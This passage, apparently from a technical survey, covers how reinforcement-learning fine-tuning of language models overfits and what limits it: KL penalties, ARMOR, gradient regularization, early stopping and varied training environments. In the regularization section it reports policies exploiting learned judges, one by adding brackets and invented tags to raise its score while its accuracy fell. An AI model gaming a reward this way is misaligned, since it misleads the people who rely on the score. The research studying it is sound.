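In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the penalty prevents overfitting once it has begun. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its AIME 2024 score peaked, then continued from the peak with different penalties, using the peak policy as the reference. Without a penalty, the score fell immediately. Values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the fall. With β = 1, the score neither fell nor improved. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated quickly.

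The team attributes this to the penalty's use of the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the policy's outputs. It penalizes outputs that the reference finds unlikely, but it can stay small even when the policy stops using most of the reference's methods. The *forward* KL divergence averages over the reference's outputs and grows without limit as the policy stops producing one of them. Raising β sharply reduced the reverse divergence but had much less effect on the forward one.

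ARMOR therefore trains on some of the reference model's solutions:

1. The current policy and the reference model both generate outputs for each prompt.
2. If the policy's outputs include successes and failures and the reference has a correct output, the program adds that output to the group.
3. The update optimizes a mixture of the two models' output probabilities.
4. In most of the runs, the reference is replaced with the current policy every 80 to 160 steps.

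Starting from the best DAPO checkpoint, ARMOR raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 15.2% to 18.1% on AIME 2025 and from 69.4% to 76.1% on AMC, another mathematics competition. The team chose checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, so these results are better evidence than the 5.9-point gain on AIME 2024. Average Pass@16 rose from 60.5% to 62.3%, so the improvement in single attempts did not reduce variety.

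Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen and Llama models on MATH and tested them on unseen problems in maths and in college physics, chemistry and biology. Models trained with the correct KL gradient did better both in maths and in the sciences. The penalty's implementation therefore affects how well training carries over to new problems, but this comparison between versions of the penalty does not show that using one is better than leaving it out.

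In the most direct comparison by type of reward, Ackermann and colleagues tested a tuned KL penalty, *gradient regularization*, and no regularization. Gradient regularization penalizes the squared size of the reward's gradient, which favors solutions where small changes in the weights barely change the reward. The idea is that exploits often depend on narrow peaks in a faulty reward, so a policy on a broad plateau is less likely to rely on an exploit. The table gives win rates for instruction following and accuracy for GSM8K, both in percent on test prompts.

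| Test task and training reward | Model parameters | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, answer checker | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, answer checker | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
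| GSM8K, language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The KL penalty helped with the two learned rewards but not with the answer checker. In one unregularized run, the policy raised its judge score by adding brackets and invented tags while its true accuracy fell. Gradient regularization did best throughout, but it needs a second gradient for every update. It also would not protect against a fault that the policy can exploit across a broad region.

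The penalty does not always prevent such exploitation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against a 14-billion-parameter judge exploited it about equally at every β from 0 to 0.1, as measured by a stronger judge. This agrees with the 2022 overoptimization study, in which the penalty acted much like early stopping. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that a penalty delayed collapse but did not prevent it when rewards were based on the model's own confidence.

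A penalty can be worth keeping for reasons other than accuracy on the trained task. *CARE-RFT* (2026) found that the penalty preserved factual accuracy and the match between a model's confidence and its correctness, but reduced the gain on MATH. The penalty on a token grows without limit as the reference model's probability for that token approaches zero. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it one in a million, the log ratio is 13.1, which can outweigh the reward for a new line of reasoning.

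*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares a method for fine-tuning image generators that has a built-in KL penalty with methods that only maximize reward. The unpenalized methods that followed the reward's gradient reached high aesthetic scores, but their pictures matched the prompts less well and became less varied. The method with the penalty avoided most of this damage. It also reuses old samples and predicts finished pictures differently, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

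### The bias of on-policy training

Reinforcement learning may keep a policy near its base model even without a penalty. It is *on-policy*, meaning the policy learns from its own current outputs. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that among the policies that solve a new task, on-policy training favors those closest to the base model in KL divergence.

In the earlier example, the model uses two correct methods with probabilities of 6% and 4%. The closest policy that always succeeds uses them 60% and 40% of the time and is 2.3 nats away. A policy that always uses the rarer method is 3.2 nats away. Supervised examples that happen to contain only the rarer method would push the model toward this more distant policy.

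One study compared how much a model forgets under supervised fine-tuning and under GRPO. It trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, in dozens of runs with different settings. It then measured each model's accuracy on the new task and its scores on older skills, such as general knowledge, programming and instruction following. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their older skills, while the supervised models lost much more. The difference was largest when the new task was mathematics.

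The team tested the explanation in a smaller experiment. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, counting any digit of the right parity as correct, and measured how much it forgot about classifying clothing. The forward KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, compared with 71% in the language models. When they trained the digit network on supervised labels chosen to minimize the divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

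Shenfeld and colleagues then separated the effect of on-policy data from the effect of learning from mistakes. A method that trained only on the policy's own correct outputs behaved like GRPO. One that also learned from wrong outputs, but took them from another model, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The source of the outputs therefore mattered more than whether the method learned from wrong ones.

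They also prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest successful policy under certain conditions, but actual gradient steps may not. As the work on repeated prompts showed, GRPO increases the probability of the more common of two correct methods faster, so a policy that starts out using them 6% and 4% of the time can end up using only the more common one. The resulting policy is 2.8 nats from the starting policy, which is closer than a policy using only the rarer method but not the closest possible.

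The experiment measured forgetting of older tasks, so it provides little evidence about the generalization gap on new prompts for the same task. The bias also doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its older skills, since a Qwen model's safety score collapsed under GRPO.

### Entropy bonuses and looser clipping

An *entropy bonus* adds α times the policy's entropy to the reward. It encourages varied outputs, which gives GRPO more differences to learn from and slows the loss of rarer methods. By the same algebra as for the KL penalty, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to *e*^(*r*/α). This probability doesn't depend on the reference model, so with an entropy bonus alone, a sensible wrong answer is as likely as gibberish that earns the same reward.

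This makes the right value of α hard to find. Suppose one output earns a reward of 1 and 999 others earn 0. With α = 0.1, the best policy chooses the rewarded output 96% of the time. With α = 0.2, it does so only 13% of the time, because there are so many other outputs.

Entropy bonuses helped in CoinRun and in training on a single maths problem, but the bonus may have contributed to the gibberish the policy eventually wrote for that problem.

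*DAPO* keeps entropy up by loosening GRPO's clipping rule, which favors tokens that are already likely. It lets a token's probability grow by up to 28% in one update, instead of 20%. A token that grew by the maximum each time would need about 16 updates to go from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 22 under the usual rule. The change prevented the rapid fall in entropy and raised the AIME 2024 score from 36% to 38%, a gain of less than one problem out of 30.

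Another option is to sample at a higher temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, but *Scaling Up RL* found that this only delayed the loss of entropy. Looser clipping and the small KL penalty worked better together. *DAPO* associates very high entropy with repetition and gibberish, so more entropy is not always an improvement.

### Stopping on a held-out score

Early stopping needs no change to the objective. The developer scores checkpoints on held-out prompts, stops training when the score no longer improves, and keeps the best checkpoint. Huang and colleagues found that the best DAPO checkpoint came at step 140 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but at step 70 for Qwen3-8B-Base, so a stopping point found for one model may not suit another. Training reward is a poor substitute for the held-out score, as *DAPO* reports that final training reward often had little correlation with validation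 accuracy.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best held-out score can overfit to the held-out problems. With 500 problems and a success rate near 74%, the standard error is about two points. If 20 equally good checkpoints had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would look about 3.7 points better than it is. The checkpoints are tested on the same problems, so their errors are partly shared and the effect is smaller, but the final result should still be measured on prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint. The validation set in *Scaling Up RL* included parts of its final benchmarks, so its scores on those benchmarks may be somewhat too high.

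An average can also hide a decline on some problems. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on MATH without regularization, accuracy on the groups of problems hardest for the untuned model fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000. Accuracy on the easiest groups rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. A developer who needs a model to solve hard problems should track accuracy on them separately.

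If the training reward is used to score the held-out set, early stopping addresses only the generalization gap. To limit the proxy gap, the developer has to decide when to stop using a more reliable measure, such as human ratings or stronger tests.

### Skipping solved prompts

*DAPO* also skips prompts whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, and keeps drawing prompts until it has a full batch with mixed results. If 60% of prompts have uniform results, an ordinary batch of 512 contains only about 205 that carry a reward signal. *DAPO* would draw about 1,280 prompts to fill the batch.

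Adding this step raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of DAPO's changes, and training reached a given score sooner despite the extra rollouts. The skipped prompts would have had zero advantages, so the benefit comes from replacing them with prompts that have nonzero advantages. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that generating the extra outputs takes more compute.

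Better use of a batch does not prevent overfitting. DAPO policies still declined on validation problems in ARMOR's experiments, and they lost rare solutions in the experiments on repeated training. DAPO keeps a prompt in the batch even when seven of eight attempts succeed. BBG goes further by removing mostly solved prompts, and it preserved Pass@256.

### Low-rank adapters and weight averaging

A low-rank adapter such as LoRA limits the change to each weight matrix by writing that change as the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This rules out most changes to the weights, though those it allows can still be large.

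Small adapters can have enough capacity for reinforcement learning, since the smallest one Thinking Machines tested matched full training on mathematics. But they don't necessarily prevent memorization. That adapter had about 3 million parameters, or 48 million bits at 16 bits each, which is enough in principle to store ten-bit answers to 4.8 million problems. Only much smaller changes to the model, like those behind the PAC-Bayes guarantees, have a useful provable limit on the generalization gap.

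Studies of the weights give mixed support. The rank-1 experiments described earlier suggest that part of an update fits only the training sample, but removing the rest of the update also harmed other skills. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised and reinforcement learning both produced full-rank changes, so rank could not explain why one caused more forgetting than the other.

*Weight averaging* combines several checkpoints, or a trained policy with its base model, by averaging each weight:

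$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-a)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+a\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$$

Averaging the fine-tuned model with the base model at *a* = 0.8 keeps 80% of every weight change, whether useful or harmful. Averaging checkpoints can instead cancel changes that come and go during training. Behavior doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so the averaged model has to be tested separately.

The evidence for weight averaging in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is weaker than for the other measures. Ackermann and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. ARMOR mixes the policy with a reference model during training, but it averages output probabilities rather than weights. Without the added correct solutions, its performance still eventually declined.

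### Effects on the two gaps and on training reward

A smaller gap is useful only if the policy still learns. In ARMOR's experiments, the strongest KL penalty prevented a decline by preventing progress as well. The table therefore shows both how each measure affects the gaps and how much it lowers training reward.

| Measure | Generalization gap | Proxy gap | Cost in training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
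| KL penalty | Usually delays overfitting | Helps with some learned rewards, fails with others | Grows with β; in the two-output example, the best reward falls from 1 to 0.76 at β = 0.3 |
| Reference resets | Can restart progress after a decline | Helped in three of four summarization models | Less than with a fixed reference, but training takes longer |
| Gradient regularization | Better test accuracy with a correct checker, though the gap itself was not measured | Strongest results with learned rewards | Slightly lower formatting reward |
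| Correct outputs from the reference model (ARMOR) | Prevented the decline on validation problems | Not tested with a faulty reward | Small in principle; needs extra rollouts |
| Entropy bonus or looser clipping | Can help by keeping more methods in use | No direct protection | High if the policy becomes too random |
| Early stopping | Limits it directly | Only with a more reliable score than the training reward | Gives up whatever later steps would have added |
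| Skipping solved prompts | Little protection by itself | None | None expected; needs extra rollouts |
| Low-rank adapters | Provable limit only for very small changes | None | Little in the mathematics tests |
| Weight averaging | Plausible but uncertain | Uncertain | Depends on how much of the change remains |

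## Training on more varied tasks, prompts and environments

Varied training tasks change which policy earns the most reward. A shortcut that works on only one kind of task earns less reward on average when training includes other kinds, so training favors other policies. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages any move away from the base model, whether the policy is learning a shortcut or a useful skill.

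Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1.0 on tasks where it works and 0.2 elsewhere, while a general method earns 0.8 everywhere. If the shortcut works on a fraction *f* of the training tasks, its average reward is 0.2 + 0.8*f*, which beats the general method only when *f* is above 75%. These figures are invented, but the tool-use experiment with planted cues had a similar threshold, between 70% and 80%.

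In the experiment with Alice and Bob, a small KL penalty barely affects a policy that always answers as Alice. If half of the training questions had label B, that policy would lose about half of its possible reward.

Added tasks help only if the shortcut fails on them. If a policy has learned to always answer A, more questions whose correct answer is A would not help. A policy that can tell its tasks apart may also learn a separate shortcut for each one. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) raises this possibility about a network that earlier researchers had trained on many games and tested on the same games. Testing for it requires kinds of task that were not in the training set.

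### More problems or more kinds of problem

Procgen agents needed up to 10,000 levels of a game to close their generalization gap, but a pretrained language model may gain little from more problems of one kind. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 or 81,000 real programming problems. Performance leveled off early in both cases, and the larger set brought little additional benefit.

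They then compared two sets of 20,000 synthetic problems. One contained a single type of task, writing a program that matches example inputs and outputs. The other had 5,000 problems of that type and 5,000 each of three other types: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a test fail.

The policy trained on four types did significantly better on mathematics than the policy trained on one type, although neither training set contained mathematics. On new programming problems, its Pass@1 was slightly lower but its Pass@10 was higher. The single-type policy also overfit to easy problems and got worse at medium ones, which the four-type policy did not.

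### Task generators and checkers

A task generator is a program that creates problems from random parameters. Paired with a checker, it can supply new problems for as long as training lasts. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released more than 100 such pairs, covering subjects from algebra to games. Some parameters set the difficulty, such as the number of nodes in a graph. Others change only the presentation, such as variable names and number formats, so the policy can't rely on fixed wording.

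Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, built 400 pairs by hand. One of them, called Integral, works as follows:

1. The program picks a difficulty level *d*, for example 2.
2. The generator builds a random formula with *d* + 2 components. One possibility is sin(2*x*), whose four components are the sine, the multiplication, the 2 and the *x*.
3. It differentiates the formula to get 2cos(2*x*) and inserts the result into a prompt that asks for an antiderivative, a function with that derivative.
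4. The policy writes an answer, such as sin(2*x*) + 5.
5. The checker differentiates the answer. The result is 2cos(2*x*), so the reward is 1. A wrong formula earns 0 and an unreadable one −1.

The checker differentiates the policy's answer, so it can accept any correct antiderivative without having to find one, which can be much harder. Similarly, the Sudoku generator hides cells in a finished grid, and the checker only tests whether the policy's grid follows the rules.

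Skills learned on generated tasks can transfer to other subjects. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on algorithmic tasks, its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 52.9% on algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% on geometry. But training on algebra lowered its score on abstract pattern puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%.

Results on outside benchmarks were weaker. Training on generated mathematics raised the Qwen model's MATH score from 48.5% to 58.2%, but raised a Llama model's only from 45.1% to 46.2%. Both models gained half a point on GSM8K, less than the standard error. Without a random-reward control, the Qwen model's large MATH gain is weak evidence that the generated tasks caused the improvement.

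### Difficulty that adapts to the policy

A generator with fixed difficulty can stop being useful, because problems that the policy always solves or always fails provide no learning signal in GRPO. Zeng and colleagues therefore adjust the difficulty of each environment separately. They start at level 0 and measure accuracy at the highest level in use. After eight problems' worth of rollouts at that level, they add the next level if accuracy is at least 90%. They keep at most four levels in use, so when they add level 6 to levels 2 to 5, they drop level 2.

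At 90% accuracy, all eight rollouts in a group are correct 43% of the time, so the next level begins while the current one still provides some signal.

In a test on sorting lists, a policy trained only on levels 0 and 1 soon mastered them and stopped learning. Training on levels 0 to 100 was inefficient because few of the problems were at a useful difficulty. This range was a weak baseline, since by the paper's formula a list has about 20 numbers at level 20 and about 41,000 at level 100. The fixed range of levels 0 to 20, which matched the test problems, is a better comparison. Adaptive difficulty did about as well as this range or better, and it did not require choosing a range to match the test in advance.

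Choosing a fixed difficulty range is harder with many environments. When Zeng and colleagues trained on 256 at once, the highest difficulty level reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12 across environments. Adaptive difficulty beat a fixed range of 0 to 20 for all four models they tried.

Adaptive difficulty can also stall at a low level. In 2018, Justesen and colleagues trained game-playing agents on generated levels whose difficulty ran from 0 to 1, rising by 0.01 after each win and falling by 0.01 after each loss. In Frogs, a game about crossing roads and rivers, agents trained this way won 57% of levels at maximum difficulty, while agents trained only at that difficulty learned nothing. In Boulderdash, a digging game, the difficulty stalled at about 0.2, and the agents scored 4.9 on the hardest levels, compared with 8.3 for agents trained only on those levels.

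Sancaktar and colleagues found that training from easy to hard improved performance on easy programming problems but tended to leave the policy weaker on hard ones. They suggest that entropy falls while the policy trains on problems it can already solve, leaving less exploration for later. Training only on problems of medium difficulty gave the best balance between speed and generalization. Zeng and colleagues' method limits the harm to performance on hard problems by dropping easy levels as the policy improves.

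### The number of environments

Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of variety by training four models, with the same training settings, on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. Each set contained all the smaller ones. Accuracy on 50 held-out environments rose each time the set grew. A single environment can already generate unlimited problems, so the improvement came from having more kinds of problem.

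Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, got a less favorable result with environments that present tasks as images. With the total held at 7,680 training samples, performance rose and fell as they added environments. They also compared training on 170 environments with training on 30, chosen at random or by a method that selects for complementary skills. The table gives scores on 30 held-out environments, as success rates for single-step tasks and normalized returns for multi-step ones.

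| Training environments | 4B model, single-step | 4B model, multi-step | 8B model, single-step | 8B model, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 at random | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 selected | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

With a fixed budget, each environment gets about 45 samples when there are 170 environments, compared with 256 when there are 30. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not have trained enough on some environments, so the full set might do better with a larger budget.

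Their selection method uses a language model to list the abilities that each environment exercises, such as identifying a target's position. It then adds environments one at a time, favoring those that cover new abilities and avoiding those that resemble or conflict with environments it has already chosen. Two environments conflict if their gradients point in opposing directions, so an update that helps one tends to hurt the other. Without the conflict rule, the smaller model scored 18.5 and 6.8, hardly better than with randomly chosen environments.

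AI laboratories report using large collections of tasks. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 checkable software tasks in more than nine programming languages, some of them made by planting bugs in existing code. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents a pipeline that generated 1,000 environments for tool-using agents, and *TRON* (2026) provides 520 generators for visual reasoning.

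In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reports that reinforcement learning on synthetic agent tasks alone substantially improved its model on other agent benchmarks, while training only on programming and search did not. The model trained on programming and search was a separate release, so the range of tasks may not be the only difference.

### Which environments preserve other skills

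A developer who can train on only a few environments needs to know which ones to choose. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta studied this in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four text environments: the WebShop shopping site, the ALFWorld household tasks, the Sokoban box-pushing puzzle and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory.

They trained an agent in one environment for 150 steps and tested it in the other three. Each result is an average over the last four checkpoints of three runs. The base model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they first fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on its own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld.

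The table shows the change in success rate from this starting model, in percentage points. A state is the text that the agent sees at each step. Failed episodes count as 50 steps, the maximum, so a high average length can mean long solutions or frequent failures.

| Training environment | Average state, in characters | Average episode, in steps | Change in the training environment | Average change in the other three |
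|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Every agent got worse in all three environments where it had not trained. Liu and colleagues conclude that the losses are smaller when the training environment's states contain more information and it requires more complex planning. The realism of the training environment did not matter much. For example, the agent trained on the abstract Sokoban puzzle had a 13.0% success rate in SciWorld, compared with 10.0% for the agent trained on ALFWorld, which is more similar to SciWorld.

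Four environments are too few to establish this pattern, and the average episode in ALFWorld is only 1.5 steps shorter than in SciWorld. The gain in the training environment predicts the losses almost as well. To separate the two explanations, the team trained longer in Sokoban, until the gain there reached 68.4 points. The average loss in the other environments grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points, which is still less than ALFWorld's 6.7 but about the same as WebShop's. So the amount of training matters as well as the environment.

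The team also tested the role of state information directly by adding irrelevant text to the states in half of the training episodes. In a household task, for example, the extra text might mention that the wall is blue or that a monitor is showing a shopping page. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same.

They repeated the comparison from a second starting model, which had briefly trained on WebShop but had no supervised stage. Across both starting models, success rose in 11 of 15 comparisons in unfamiliar environments, fell in three and stayed the same in one, for an average gain of 2.8 points. The largest gain was in WebShop, where a Sokoban agent's success rate rose from 15.0% to 24.8%. Progress in the training environment was nearly unaffected.

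The extra text reduced the damage, but the agents still performed worse than their starting models in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Inserting shopping pages into household tasks would expose the agent to text from WebShop, one of the test environments, so some of the gain could come from familiarity with that text.

The supervised stage helped agents retain their performance in the environments it covered. Training on Sokoban reduced success in WebShop from 34.4% to 15.0% for agents without that stage, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% for agents with it. In Sokoban, which was not part of the supervised data, agents with the supervised stage lost more performance than those without it.

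Letting the agent reason in writing before it acted also helped. After training on ALFWorld, agents that reasoned succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks, compared with 1.0% for agents that did not. The agents trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so the gap may reflect what they learned in training, their inability to reason during the test, or both.

### Mixtures of subjects

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Guru, a set of 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. In the simulation problems, the model has to work out what a program outputs or what input it received.

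To study transfer, researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when they trained on other domains. Their performance on logic, simulation and table problems improved meaningfully only when they trained on problems from the same domain. The researchers attribute this difference to pretraining, which covers the first three domains much more heavily. A training mixture therefore has to include the less familiar domains that the developer cares about.

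Removing problems that were too easy improved performance within a domain but reduced transfer to others. This weakens the case for training only on problems at the limit of the policy's ability, because easy problems may teach the policy behaviors that transfer.

Training on several domains together can also cause interference between them. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports little interference and finds that subjects that rely heavily on reasoning helped each other somewhat. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on four domains together did worse than separately trained models in mathematics, chat and instruction following, with a smaller gap in programming. A joint run that lasts no longer than each separate run gives the model less practice in each domain, which could explain part of such a gap.

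The form of the input can affect how much environments interfere with each other in joint training, even when the tasks stay the same. Zhu and colleagues presented the same environments as text and as images, then compared one model trained on all the environments with separate models trained on each. Joint training lowered the average score from 70.4 to 69.5 with text and from 48.4 to 43.2 with images. Gradients from different environments also conflicted more when the input was images.

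*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes changing the proportions of a mixture during training by repeatedly choosing which domain to train on. The method favors domains where the policy is currently learning and where the gradient suggests an update will also help other domains. A plain random mixture can also work, as it did for Xi and colleagues.

### Overfitting to the generator

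When a generator makes a new problem for every prompt, training reward measures performance on unseen problems. The generalization gap is then close to zero, even if the policy has learned peculiarities of the generator. Researchers can detect this overfitting only by testing the policy on tasks from another source.

In the 2018 game experiments, the Frogs agents that won 57% of the hardest generated levels won none of the five human-designed levels. One of those five has a river in the starting row, which the generator could not produce, but Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain the failures on the other four.

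In a simplified version of Zelda, agents trained on four human-designed levels scored 1.91 on a fifth, while agents trained on an endless supply of generated levels scored at most 0.96 on it. On difficult generated levels, the agents trained on generated levels scored up to 4.51, compared with 2.37 for those trained on human-designed levels. Transfer was much better in Solarfox, where agents trained on generated levels at maximum difficulty scored about as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones.

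Zeng and colleagues' 50 held-out environments come from the same hand-built suite as the training environments, so improvement on them could partly reflect a shared style. Their tests on outside benchmarks are stronger evidence. They started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model that had stopped improving on its original data, and trained it on all 400 environments. The model's average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. More training on the original data took over three times as much computing time and raised the score by only 0.49 points. The new data also had adaptive difficulty, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

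Generated tasks can also be too simple. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) states that test tasks for agents using a computer terminal are often much more complex than generated training tasks, and that no practical training set can cover every kind of real task.

### Tasks without a reliable checker

Creative writing and long research reports have no simple test of correctness, and their difficulty is hard to control. Even for checkable tasks, Zeng and colleagues found that language models often wrote ambiguous prompts or unreliable checkers, so they built their environments by hand. Each new checker can introduce errors, so training on a wider range of tasks can reduce overfitting to the prompts but still leave a proxy gap.

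Training can mix checkable tasks with chat prompts and score both with a reward model. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), this kept the gains in mathematics and added most of the possible gains on open-ended tasks. But if one reward model scores every task, adding more tasks may not expose a mistake the model makes on all of them. Scoring outputs with several different rewards addresses this problem more directly.

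### Varied prompts and varied outputs

Training on varied prompts does not guarantee that a policy's outputs will be varied. A policy can train on thousands of kinds of task and still produce nearly the same solution every time it sees a given prompt. GRPO favors the most common correct method on each prompt, however many other prompts there are. Outputs can also vary without varied prompts, as they did when a policy was trained on a single maths problem with an entropy reward.

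The two kinds of variety can still affect each other because all prompts share the same weights. A method that is rare on one problem may be the best one on another, where training will reinforce it. This may help explain why Sancaktar and colleagues' policy trained on four types of task had a higher Pass@10 on programming despite a slightly lower Pass@1. PromptRL increased both kinds of variety by rewriting image descriptions.
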